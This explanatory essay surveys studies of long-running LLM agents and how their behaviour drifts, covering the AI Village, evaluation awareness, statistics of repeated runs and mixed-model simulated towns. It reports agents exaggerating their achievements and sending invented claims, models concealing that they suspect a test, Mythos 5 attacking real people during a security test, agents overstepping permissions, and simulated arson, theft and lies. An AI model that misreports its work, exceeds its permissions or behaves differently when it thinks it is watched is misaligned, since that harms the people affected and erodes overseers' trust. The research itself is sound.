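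Agents in the AI Village manage their own memories. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that after every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts an agent to choose what to record in its notes, then starts a new session with the updated notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent shortens them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so hostility toward another agent recorded during a merchandise contest may persist into a debate.

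Observers saw clear differences between developers' models. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that Claude agents led on nearly every goal but exaggerated their achievements. Opus 4, for example, claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them. OpenAI's agents tended to abandon the assigned goal for spreadsheets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to catastrophise, and spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped when it was misclicking.

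Whether these habits count as drift depends partly on how early they appeared. GPT-5 began its first goal by creating a spreadsheet, so that habit was there from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more. It joined on 24 April 2025 and at first worked dutifully on art, but became more pessimistic that summer. Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers* used a word list to score the emotional tone of Gemini's chat messages and found that negative words peaked around 15 July, near the time Gemini published a plea for help. Gemini's average negativity over its whole stay was barely above that of OpenAI's o3, so the average alone would have hidden this episode.

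The decline also came just after the organisers closed the chat to human visitors, who had often helped agents that were stuck. The cause may have been Gemini's own accumulated notes, or the loss of the people who used to explain its mistakes.

### How a grievance grows in memory

At one point, Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory contained 38 entries about errors in its computer's interface. Tekofsky uses this example in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* to explain why an agent's belief that its interface is faulty is hard to correct. If a human tells the agent that the interface is fine and that it clicked in the wrong place, that adds one entry against 38. If the agent then kept a random quarter of its memory, about nine or ten of the error entries would remain, while the correction would have only a one in four chance of being kept.

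When agents compress their memory, they choose what to cut and sometimes change the meaning of what they keep, which may be where model-specific drift comes in. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that some social media threads consisted of agents talking to themselves in circles, and listed which ones to avoid. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) compares two versions of the memory file and finds that Gemini later turned this note into a warning that the threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". Nothing had happened in between to justify the alarm, so it came from the rewriting itself. Small biases add up in a similar way when copies of a model pass a text along a chain.

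Claims of success can grow in the same way. In a campaign to reduce poverty, the agents offered charities a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and Heifer International sent a polite rejection that was probably automatic. The agents recorded it as a sign of approval. By the end of the campaign, Kozobarich writes, they were telling people that the charity's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential recipients. She argues that compression preserves conclusions but drops the doubts attached to them. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the agents, wrote of its own notes that it would "act as though the compression is lossless."

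A correction can last, however. In 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro came to treat its computer as a battleground with a "hostile, intelligent adversary" and wrote a manifesto about it. On 22 June (AI Digest, *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!*, 2026), the organisers asked the other agents to help. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, the agents persuaded it not to change its firewall and to run some basic checks, and within nine minutes it accepted that everything worked. The correction was still in its memory a week later.

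But Gemini 2.5 Pro then went back to blaming bugs for its misclicks. It no longer spoke of an adversary but still found fault with the machine, so the content had changed while the form remained, as at the radio stations. It had also recovered from its first crisis in 2025 after a pep talk from the staff, but later developed a second one. Its weights may make it prone to these crises, or traces of the first may have stayed in its notes.

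### Changes between versions

Newer versions lost some of these habits. o3 invented a phone, a budget and a list of 93 contacts, and regularly left its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets. Tekofsky found neither habit in GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without the distress that Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. The Claude agents changed mainly in output. Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in the chess tournament, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8.

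But a model's good behavior at the start is weak evidence of how it will behave later. About five months into the project, Tekofsky wrote that the newly arrived GPT-5 seemed free of its predecessors' problems, though she added that it was too soon to tell. By the end of the year, she described both GPT-5 and o3 as notorious for working on spreadsheets for weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so it had been in the Village for a few weeks at most by the end of the year, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's negative language took nearly twelve weeks to peak. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 also did busywork, repeatedly searching the Village's history for news of what the other agents were doing.

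The two Gemini versions may also be more alike than a comparison of their moods suggests. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, by outside observers Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes both agents giving grand names to small problems and treating ordinary failures as hostility. The agents differed in how they responded to correction. When Binksmith told them that most of their bugs were user errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this and recorded it in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation". After one such correction, Gemini 3 Pro asked for a human volunteer to test the bugs independently, and later remembered disproving them by itself.

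This is some evidence of a family trait that survives a change of version, but Kozobarich and Horwitz knew which agent they were watching and describe their essay as far from rigorous. They also noticed that both agents' visible reasoning had suddenly become breezy, with frequent use of the phrase "easy peasy". They suspect that a separate model was summarising the reasoning, in which case the new tone may have come from the summaries rather than the agents.

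Counts of messages avoid some of the trouble with portraits. According to the profile pages AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* and AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the two agents worked at almost the same pace but talked at very different rates:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Active hours | 2,038 | 1,166 |
| Computer actions per hour | 176 | 169 |
| Chat messages | 43,181 | 3,330 |
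| Chat messages per hour | 21 | 3 |

With a sevenfold gap within one family, a family average might mean little. According to an automatic summary on the older agent's page, that agent sent hundreds of near-identical messages announcing that it would wait, which could account for part of the gap. The agents also joined almost eleven months apart, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's total includes months when humans were in the chat.

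Tekofsky's earlier analysis of the chat covered 12 agents over 24 weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the most words overall and GPT-4.1 the most per message, while Grok 4 sent the shortest messages. She attributes most of the variation in chattiness to the scaffold and the speed of each model's connection. OpenAI's models came first for positive tone, variety of vocabulary and formality, but a different model led on each, so these are hardly traits of the family. Half the agents came from OpenAI, and she points out that the company would come first on all three measures by chance one time in eight. Her analysis also covers other measures, such as emoji use, that show no clear pattern by developer, so the chance of finding some three measures that OpenAI leads is higher than one in eight.

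### What the organisers warn about

Tekofsky calls the Village an existence proof, not a controlled experiment. Each model has one persistent instance with one memory, so its behaviour could come from the model or from what happened to that instance. She asks, for example, whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would develop the same pattern. The closest match to a second copy was another instance of Claude Opus 4.5, which ran in a different scaffold for four months. Binksmith reports no major difference in competence between the two instances but does not compare their habits.

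The agents also influence one another. Every agent lost more than eight hours to a contact list that o3 had imagined, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints led Claude agents to doubt their own computers, which were working. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined in the last days of the 2026 fundraiser and took up the group's existing habits of spamming message boards and waiting. Newcomers may also work alongside different agents, because the organisers usually put the most capable model from each leading developer in one chat room and all the others in a second.

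The agents' instructions also differ slightly. Binksmith writes that Gemini agents receive extra reminders, such as to look up a button's coordinates before clicking it. These reminders correct the mistakes that contributed to Gemini 2.5 Pro's despair, so they could partly explain why its successors have been calmer.

The organisers did repeat one goal, raising money for charity, but the conditions were hard to reproduce in a live setting, partly because the earlier agents had changed the environment that later ones worked in. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025 and $510 in 2026, although the later models were more capable. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to AI fundraisers no longer being new to the public. The rules had also changed. In 2025 Claude agents tried to send around 300 emails to charities and others, most of them with invented claims, and the organisers now have to approve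 any approach to strangers. In 2026 the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

The full transcripts are available to researchers, who could count how often each agent performed particular acts each week. This would show whether an agent's habits grew over time, though not why they did.

### When a model suspects a test

Simulated settings avoid many of the drawbacks of live ones, but models increasingly recognise when they are in a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

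A model can consider that it might be being tested without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own audit of the model comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through each transcript, and a judge scored how far a suspicion of being tested was tied to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the two were tied in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed what the model did, or in which direction.

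This could create differences between models that would not exist outside the test. Take two invented models that both steal in 2 per cent of cases when they believe they are being tested and in 20 per cent when they don't. One believes it 90 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent:

Suspicious model: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

Trusting model: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%

The trusting model looks nearly four times as dishonest in a simulation, even though both models would steal at the same rate in a real shop that neither suspected was simulated. Growing suspicion could also be mistaken for drift. An agent that gradually accumulates signs that its world is artificial may change its behaviour because of what it now believes about the setting, while still being disposed to act as before in a real shop. Emergence World's agents had up to fifteen days to collect such signs.

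Checking an agent's messages for signs that it suspects a test would catch only some of this. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor correctly identified them 72 per cent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent of interactions.

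A radio station with real callers, or a shop with real debts, gives a model better grounds to treat consequences as real, but the model may still not do so. In the AI Village, Gemini 3 Pro gave the date in its reasoning as "December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". Kozobarich and Horwitz think the model's tendency to distrust any date after its training data ends makes it more prone to treat its setting as a simulation. If so, live settings would work less well for some models than for others.

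A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond an AISI security test and tried to attack real, uninvolved people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results. A model's stated belief that its targets are simulated may therefore be as much an excuse for attacking as a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in one.

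## How well repeated runs agree

Researchers can rerun a simulation as often as their budget allows, but they can't rerun a radio station's first five months. If repeated runs agree, the result probably reflects the model and the set-up, whereas disagreement means that part of it was luck. Most studies of long-running agents have run each model only once or a few times, so it matters how much a few runs can show.

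### What ten agents are worth

Counting a town of ten agents as one observation is exactly right for an outcome like extinction, which can happen only once per town. For an outcome that each agent has separately, such as its number of thefts, the ten are worth somewhere between one and ten observations. The exact number depends on the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 if they are identical. A run with k agents is worth

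k / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

independent agents. Ten agents are worth 5.3 if the ICC is 0.1, and only 1.8 if it is 0.5.

Zheng and colleagues estimated ICCs between −0.08 and 0.13 for their copies of Qwen. The highest value came from copies that had never talked to one another, so these estimates don't show that discussion made agents more alike in how much they changed. Each estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only five to eight runs. Agents who rob each other and vote on each other's laws could well have a higher ICC than agents who discuss a budget. Estimating the ICC takes several runs, so anyone with only one run per model should assume the highest possible value and count each town as one observation.

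### Identical copies, with and without conversation

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which copies of Qwen discussed a budget for 30 rounds, is a good example of treating runs as the unit of analysis. The eight copies in a run differed only in their private briefings. In the grants scenario, for example, some copies read data that favoured education and others read data that favoured green space and mental health. The copies then talked in pairs within two separate groups of four. Copies in the comparison runs received the same briefings and answered the same personality questionnaire, which was unrelated to budgets, but never talked.

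Averaging each copy's drift score (its total change across the five traits) over the eight copies gives one number per run:

| Scenario | Eight runs with discussion | Five runs without | Difference in averages | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community grants | 1.38 to 2.06 | 0.38 to 1.19 | 0.917 | 0.0008 |
| Retraining workers | 0.94 to 2.38 | 0.38 to 0.94 | 0.912 | 0.0039 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if discussion had no effect. In that case, any five of the 13 scores were equally likely to come from the runs without discussion, and there are 1,287 ways to choose five scores from 13. For the grants scenario, only the actual division gives a difference as large as the one observed, so p is 1/1,287. For the workers scenario, five divisions do, so p is 5/1,287.

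The difference is reliable but modest, at about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. The two averages are almost equal, but with discussion, runs varied more in the workers scenario (standard deviation 0.44) than in the grants scenario (0.22). One workers run moved no further than a run without discussion.

Conversation may not be the main cause. In five more runs per scenario, each copy reasoned about the budget privately, with as many calls to the model as in the discussion runs but no partner. These copies scored 0.69 and 0.71 above the ones that did nothing, about three quarters of the effect of discussion. The remaining gaps of 0.23 and 0.20 could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). The experiment shows that 30 rounds of accumulated text change a model's answers, but not how much other agents add. Kong and colleagues also found that a single model levelled off in the same way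 as a group, which suggests that a partner may not be necessary.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other models, using three runs per condition. Averaged over the two scenarios, discussion increased drift in all five, by between 0.09 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 3.13 for Qwen3-VL-32B. For DeepSeek-V3, the effect was slightly negative in one scenario. They then tested some models with eight runs in one condition and five in the other, and the estimates changed considerably even though these larger samples included the original runs. Llama-4-Scout's effect rose from 0.10 to 0.53 in the grants scenario and from 0.54 to 1.13 in the workers scenario.

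DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini showed clear effects in both scenarios of the larger test, and GPT-4.1-mini showed almost none. GLM-4.7-Flash answered the questionnaire so erratically that its results were close to those of random answers. These scores measure how much each model changed, so they can't show whether the models changed in different directions.

### The arithmetic of few runs

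The same counting argument limits what a small comparison of two models can show. Suppose each model has three runs, and all three runs of one model are more violent than all three of the other. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and the two most extreme are the observed division and the same division with the models swapped. A two-sided test counts both, so p is 2/20, or 0.10, which is the lowest value possible with three runs per model, however large the difference between them.

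| Runs per model | Ways to divide the runs | Lowest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Zheng and colleagues ran into this limit when they switched off their agents' structured memory. In one scenario, three runs with discussion drifted 1.71 points more than three runs with neither discussion nor briefings. That difference is nearly twice the main effect, but p was exactly 0.10. A t-test can give a lower p-value from the same data, but it assumes that results follow a bell curve. Three runs are too few to check that assumption, and it would be a poor one for towns that either collapse or thrive.

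When more models are compared, each comparison needs a lower p-value. Four models make six pairs, and a common correction for six tests requires p below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Five runs per model are just enough to get there. Testing whether the model matters at all takes fewer runs because the test pools every model's runs, which is why Szeider's three runs per model were informative. For a claim about families, the sample size is the number of versions, not runs. With three versions of Claude and three of GPT, p can't fall below 0.10 even if each version has a hundred runs.

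Runs can also easily agree on direction by chance. If a measure is equally likely to rise or fall, it will move the same way in all of three runs one time in four. A study that tracks five independent measures has a 76 per cent chance of seeing at least one move the same way in every run if it uses three runs, but only a 4 per cent chance if it uses eight. Two of Qwen's traits rose in all eight runs of the grants scenario, which would be unlikely by chance.

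Estimating the rate of outcomes like extinction also takes many runs. If a town dies out in all three runs, its true extinction rate could still be as low as 37 per cent, because at that rate all three runs would end in extinction about 5 per cent of the time.

One run can show that something is possible, such as a town of Claude agents going fifteen days without a crime. Two or three runs can show that an outcome is unstable, because a single disagreement is enough, but agreement among so few is only weak evidence that it is stable. Emergence World's unpublished repeats could help a great deal in judging stability, if there were enough of them.

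### How small differences grow

Repeat runs can differ even when researchers remove every obvious source of randomness. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), committees of five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and chose one of three options. Identical committees run through a commercial provider diverged even at temperature zero.

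The provider's servers could have caused this, so Shimao and colleagues also ran committees on their own hardware with every setting fixed. Exact repeats were then identical throughout. They also tested 20 versions of each of 12 scenarios, changing the wording or layout but not the facts. The committees diverged across versions and often reached different decisions. Committees whose members each gave one independent judgement were often less sensitive to these changes, so discussion probably amplified differences that the wording had introduced.

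To measure the speed of divergence, they averaged the members' preferences in each round and calculated the distance D between runs. They then fitted

D(t) ≈ D(3) × e^(λ(t − 3))

where t is the round. In one health-policy scenario run through the provider, committees of one model had a λ of 0.022 when members had no special roles, and 0.054 when they did. Over the 17 rounds from round 3 to round 20, the distance between runs grew about 1.5-fold in the first case and 2.5-fold in the second. This is much slower than "chaos" might suggest, and Shimao and colleagues don't claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense. When they let members see fewer past arguments, 3 instead of 15, divergence slowed in all four scenarios tested.

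A follow-up experiment examined how one word can redirect a discussion. A model picks each token by comparing scores, and sometimes the top two are nearly tied. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) altered the internal state of a small Qwen model at selected tokens. At near-ties, the text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials. Where the top token had a clear lead, the text did not change in any of 2,560 trials. Some of the alterations were very large, but the difference remained when those were excluded.

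Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then let the committee continue from 15 of the changed texts. The wording stayed different in all 15, members' preferences or the decision changed in four, and the final decision changed in three. These three cases show that one near-tie can be enough to change a decision, but they don't measure how often this happens in normal use, because the 15 cases were chosen for having text that had already changed.

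Drift can have a repeatable direction despite this sensitivity. Nobody can forecast London's weather on a particular day next January, but that day will probably be colder than a day in July. Similarly, two runs may contain entirely different conversations, yet both end with agents that are more extraverted than when they started.

### Agreement by luck

A group can also settle on something for no particular reason. Tanaka (2026) calls this "memetic drift" in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*. The word "drift" is used as in genetics, where a variant can spread by chance without being better than the alternatives.

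Tanaka studied a naming game, in which agents name an object and nobody rewards them for choosing any particular name. In the mathematical model, each agent has a probability of using each name. At every step, chance picks a speaker and a listener. The speaker draws a name from its own probabilities and says it, and the listener moves a fraction α of the way towards what it heard:

new probability = (1 − α) × old probability + α × message

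where the message is 1 for the name spoken and 0 for every other name.

Suppose the names are Cat and Dog, every agent starts at 50 per cent for each, and α is 0.2. The first speaker has no preference and happens to say "Cat". The listener's probability of saying "Cat" rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60 per cent. When the listener becomes a speaker, it is more likely to say "Cat" than "Dog", and if it does, it raises a third agent's probability of saying "Cat" too. Over many exchanges, these chance choices accumulate until nearly every agent uses the same name. This happens only because each speaker has to choose one name even when its belief is uncertain. If speakers could transmit "50 per cent each", the probabilities would never change.

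Without any bias, each name wins equally often over many runs. Now suppose speakers lean slightly towards Cat. For a group of N agents, Tanaka's approximation for the chance that Cat wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−N × h / α))

where h is the strength of the bias. If h is 0.005, an undecided agent says "Cat" 50.1 per cent of the time. With α still at 0.2, Cat wins about 55 per cent of the time in a group of eight and practically always in a group of 800.

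Experiments with GPT-4o followed this pattern. Groups of eight settled on different names in different runs, while groups of 800 consistently chose Cat. In games with made-up names, the number of exchanges needed for agreement grew roughly with the square of the group's size for both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. A later version of the work, *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), also tests the model's predictions on a choice between city budget plans and offers the model as a baseline for telling whether a group has combined evidence or only amplified noise.

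Real agents differ from those in the theoretical model because they have goals and don't meet at random, but the model still suggests two cautions. In a town of ten, chance may hide an AI model's weak bias, so repeated runs can disagree even if the bias exists. In very large towns, two AI models with tiny, opposite biases could settle on opposite conventions every time, so a perfectly repeatable difference between towns could come from models that hardly differ.

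### One persona in three formats

Repeating a run with the same prompt can't show whether the result depends on that prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, formatted this description as plain prose, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

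When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, agents with the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents with the prose. The size of the effect depended on the model:

| Model | Change in cooperation with persona format |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | about 1 point |

A ranking of these models could therefore depend on format. For example, if one model cooperated 90 per cent of the time with prose and 14 per cent with a list, and another cooperated 50 per cent of the time with either, the first would rank higher with prose but lower with a list. Thirty repeat runs in one format would make the researcher more confident in that ranking without showing that the other format reverses it.

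The payoffs against an opponent that always cooperates suggest why the effect was so large. An agent facing this opponent earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the prose, the largest gap possible, so the table agents must have defected in essentially every round and the prose agents in essentially none. Agents with the list earned 1.46 points less than the table agents, which implies that they cooperated about 73 per cent of the time. The gap in cooperation between prose and list was about 27 percentage points against this fixed opponent but 76 when both players could react to each other, probably because of retaliation.

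Invalid answers may also have affected the results. If an agent twice failed to give a valid answer, the program recorded a defection, so a format that confused a model would make it look less cooperative. DeepSeek's stability could also have a simple cause, such as a strong tendency to make the same move whatever the prompt.

Other choices mattered less. Changing how the program displayed the history of play usually changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by less than ten points. Ye and colleagues also built a simulated social network in which 100 agents discussed AI regulation. Giving the best-connected positions to different camps changed how strongly agents kept to their own side, but most interactions stayed within a camp in every arrangement. The length of the agents' memory and how often they were active had no detectable effect.

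The practical remedy is to repeat runs across several wordings. Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of 20 points between wordings and 10 points between runs of the same wording. The uncertainty in a model's average is then

√(20²/wordings + 10²/total runs)

That comes to about 20 points with 25 runs of one wording, but only about 9 when the 25 runs are split evenly across five wordings.

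### Rates that barely move

Some measurements repeat almost exactly. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 office and computing tasks. Each task could supposedly be completed within the agent's permissions but also offered a tempting shortcut outside them. For example, an agent asked to draft an email might search a manager's mailbox for background. The paper uses "drift" to mean overstepping permissions within a task, not changing over a long run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57 per cent of its attempts. Over four repeats of the benchmark, the standard deviation of the rate was below 2 percentage points for every model.

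That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each rate averages hundreds of tasks. If Claude had flipped a biased coin on every task, with no consistency at all, the standard deviation would still have been

√(0.57 × 0.43 / 648) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. Results for individual tasks are better evidence. With independent coin flips, Claude would have overstepped at least once in four attempts on about 97 per cent of tasks. It actually did so on 66 per cent. On those tasks it overstepped in about 86 per cent of attempts, compared with the 59 per cent that coin flips would give. The same temptations therefore caught the same model again and again, and others rarely did.

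The rates also differ by family. They ranged from 43 to 61 per cent for five Qwen versions, from 24 to 32 for three Mistral versions and from 3 to 17 for three Llama versions. But the Llama models completed far fewer tasks, so they probably had fewer chances to overstep. Task selection may also have affected the rates. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if two trial models, one Qwen and one Llama, overstepped at least twice in eight attempts between them. Each of those two models then had the highest rate in its family.

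### Same direction, different stories

*MicroVerse* tests whether a direction of drift survives a change to the scaffold. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MicroVerse*, placed 25 characters, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where water was scarce. Each character had a permanent description of its values and an editable copy, which it could revise when it stopped to reflect. It reflected once its new memories had accumulated enough importance, and the researchers tried three thresholds, with one 40-step run for each:

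| Threshold | Characters that revised themselves | Net new rules protecting others, among seven ruthless characters |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | +2 |
| 80 | 2 | +2 |
| 150 | 1 | 0 |

Ruthless characters' self-descriptions became slightly more considerate at the two lower thresholds. Two runs would agree in direction half the time by chance, and one of the seven characters started with no moral rules, so it could only gain them. Ng and colleagues call the evidence on direction limited. The self-descriptions also may not match how the characters acted.

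Their earlier pilot had nine longer runs under three levels of scarcity. Self-deception was the most common theme, appearing in 27 of the 111 new rules (for example, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy"). The fates of individual characters varied much more. A character named Hale revised its identity five times in one run, but in six others it died before it could reflect. The self-deception theme might be typical of Claude Haiku, but with no other model for comparison, it could equally come from the prompt, which asked characters to compare their old and new selves.

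Across these studies, averages over many decisions and broad ways of responding recur most reliably. Qwen's personality answers moved in the same direction in run after run, and Ko and Geiping's three seeds led to similar regions of text. Single events recur poorly, including which name wins, which option a committee picks and who survives. Chance differences tend to cancel out in an average, but they can decide a close vote. Exact counts also vary. Identical copies of Qwen in the same scenario drifted more than twice as far in some runs as in others.

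A town's overall regime usually stays similar across runs, as averages do, but it can vary like a single event if the town is near a tipping point. If a few early thefts determine whether agents can recharge, the same model could produce a thriving town in one run and an extinct one in the next.

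## What company does to a model's direction

Most of the runs described so far kept a model alone or among copies of itself, but agents from different developers already interact, as in the AI Village. If the direction of drift depends only on the model, a Grok agent should change in much the same way whichever agents surround it. If it also depends on the population, a town of ten Grok agents may be a poor guide to how three of them would behave among agents from other developers.

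### Four models in one town

The fifth town in Emergence World had the usual ten roles, but three of its agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, three on Grok 4.1 Fast, two on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two on GPT-5-mini. Only three agents were alive after fifteen days, so at least two of the five Claude and Gemini agents died, although nobody died in the all-Claude or all-Gemini towns. One of the dead was probably Mira, which ran on Gemini. When Akkil and colleagues announced the results, they described Mira casting the deciding vote for its own removal. They did not name the town, but it could not have been the all-Claude or all-Gemini town, or the GPT-5-mini town, where nobody voted.

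In their later paper, Akkil and colleagues compare each model's rate of violations in the mixed town with its rate in its own town. They conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms around it, and call this "normative drift". Their figures are in the first and last columns below:

| Model | Own town, published | Own town, crimes only | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | about 3.6% | 4.2% |
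| Grok | 4.6% | about 2.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | about 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0.04% |

The published comparison probably mixes two measures. The mixed-town rates count explicit acts, such as the three among Claude agents' 8,168 actions, but the single-town rates seem to count everything the classifier flagged. The middle column gives estimated rates for crimes alone. By those estimates, Grok's rate fell about fivefold rather than tenfold, and Gemini's rose slightly instead of falling.

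The number of crimes in the mixed town is also uncertain. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, but the total in the announcement was 352, and Akkil and colleagues have not explained the difference. It might come from an earlier definition of the crime indicator that included threats, but the breakdown also contains at least one threat, listed as violence. The breakdown lists 28 fires set by an agent called Flora, while a narrative account in the same paper lists 56.

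The totals for the single-model towns appeared in the same announcement as the 352, so 352 may be the fairer figure to compare them with. If the missing 115 crimes were spread among the agents in proportion to the known ones, Grok's rate in the mixed town would be about 0.7 per cent and Gemini's about 6 per cent. Grok's rate would still have fallen, but there would be even less evidence that living with other models restrained Gemini.

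Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour had saturated or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. The announcement links the plateau to the deaths of seven agents, a simpler explanation.

### Three agents with one model

Of the three Gemini agents, Flora committed 114 violations, Mira 102 and Anchor 3. Flora and Mira account for 91 per cent of the 237. Anchor was the conflict mediator, but its instructions recommend physical confrontations.

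Anchor had less time to offend. Its published offence rate implies about 500 actions, compared with roughly 1,500 for Flora and 3,300 for Mira. But its rate was also much lower, at 0.6 per cent against 7.8 for Flora and 3.1 for Mira. One Grok agent (1.4 per cent) and one GPT-5-mini agent (2.0 per cent) also had higher rates than Anchor. If Anchor had been the only Gemini agent in town, Gemini would have looked like a violent model that became peaceful among well-behaved neighbours.

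Akkil and colleagues argue that the rates depend on the model rather than the role. Their example is Kade, the risk researcher, whose rate was 0.07 per cent on Claude and 3.6 per cent on Grok. But the first figure comes from the mixed town and the second from the all-Grok town, so Kade's neighbours changed along with its model. Rerunning the mixed town several times, with the models rotated among the roles, would separate the effects of role and model.

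### Contagion or retaliation

In the announcement, Akkil and colleagues write that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" alongside agents from other model families, and suggest that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is one episode involving Kade, one of the two Claude agents. By the tenth day, Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none.

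All three acts targeted the agent that had burned Kade's home. Nobody set fires in the Claude town, so we can't tell from it how a Claude agent responds to arson. Kade may have picked up a norm from its neighbours, or it may have had the same disposition all along and been provoked for the first time.

The Claude agents had 18 verified deceptions in their own town and none in the mixed town, where the classifier's four flags on them were all false alarms. At the rate in their own town, they would have had seven or eight over the same number of actions as they took in the mixed town, but these lies come in bursts, so the absence could be chance. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had ten verified deceptions in total, twice as many as all ten agents in the Gemini town.

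Retaliation could also explain much of the fall in Grok's crime rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a Grok agent hits back 90 per cent of the time when someone punches it and that other agents never do. In an all-Grok town, each unprovoked punch then leads to a fight of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, punches on average. In the mixed town, only two of a Grok agent's nine neighbours run on Grok. If it picks its victim at random, the average fight has

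7/9 × 1 + 2/9 × 10 = 3 punches

The Grok agents would throw 70 per cent fewer punches for every fight they started, even though none of them had become gentler. The Grok town had chains of retaliation from the first evening, so the mechanism is plausible, but the 90 per cent figure is invented.

### Pull, contraction and dominance

A debate between two models is easier to analyse than a town. Ko and Geiping paired different models in the same twenty-turn debates they had used for self-play, and asked how far each model ended from where it usually did.

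Let s(A) be the point where model A ends when it debates a copy of itself on some topic, and m(A) the point where it ends when it debates model B on that topic. The partnerward pull on A is the share of the way from s(A) to s(B) that A has moved:

pull on A = (m(A) − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / |s(B) − s(A)|²

Contraction measures how much closer together the two models end than they would have done separately:

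contraction = 1 − |m(A) − m(B)| / |s(A) − s(B)|

Dominance shows which of them moved more:

dominance of A over B = pull on B − pull on A

Suppose A usually ends at 0 and B at 10, but together they end at 2 and 5. The pull is then 0.2 on A and 0.5 on B, contraction is 70 per cent, and A's dominance is 0.3.

Models usually became more alike in company, but the distance between them contracted by only 23.6 per cent on average across 17 pairings. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average pull of 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.665. Nano debated only its sibling GPT-4o mini, so its figure doesn't measure how easily other models influence it in general.

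Those two GPT models also contracted most, by 68 per cent. They were the only pair from one family, which is too few to attribute the contraction to shared family. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash came next, contracting by 53 per cent, while the pair of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash did not contract.

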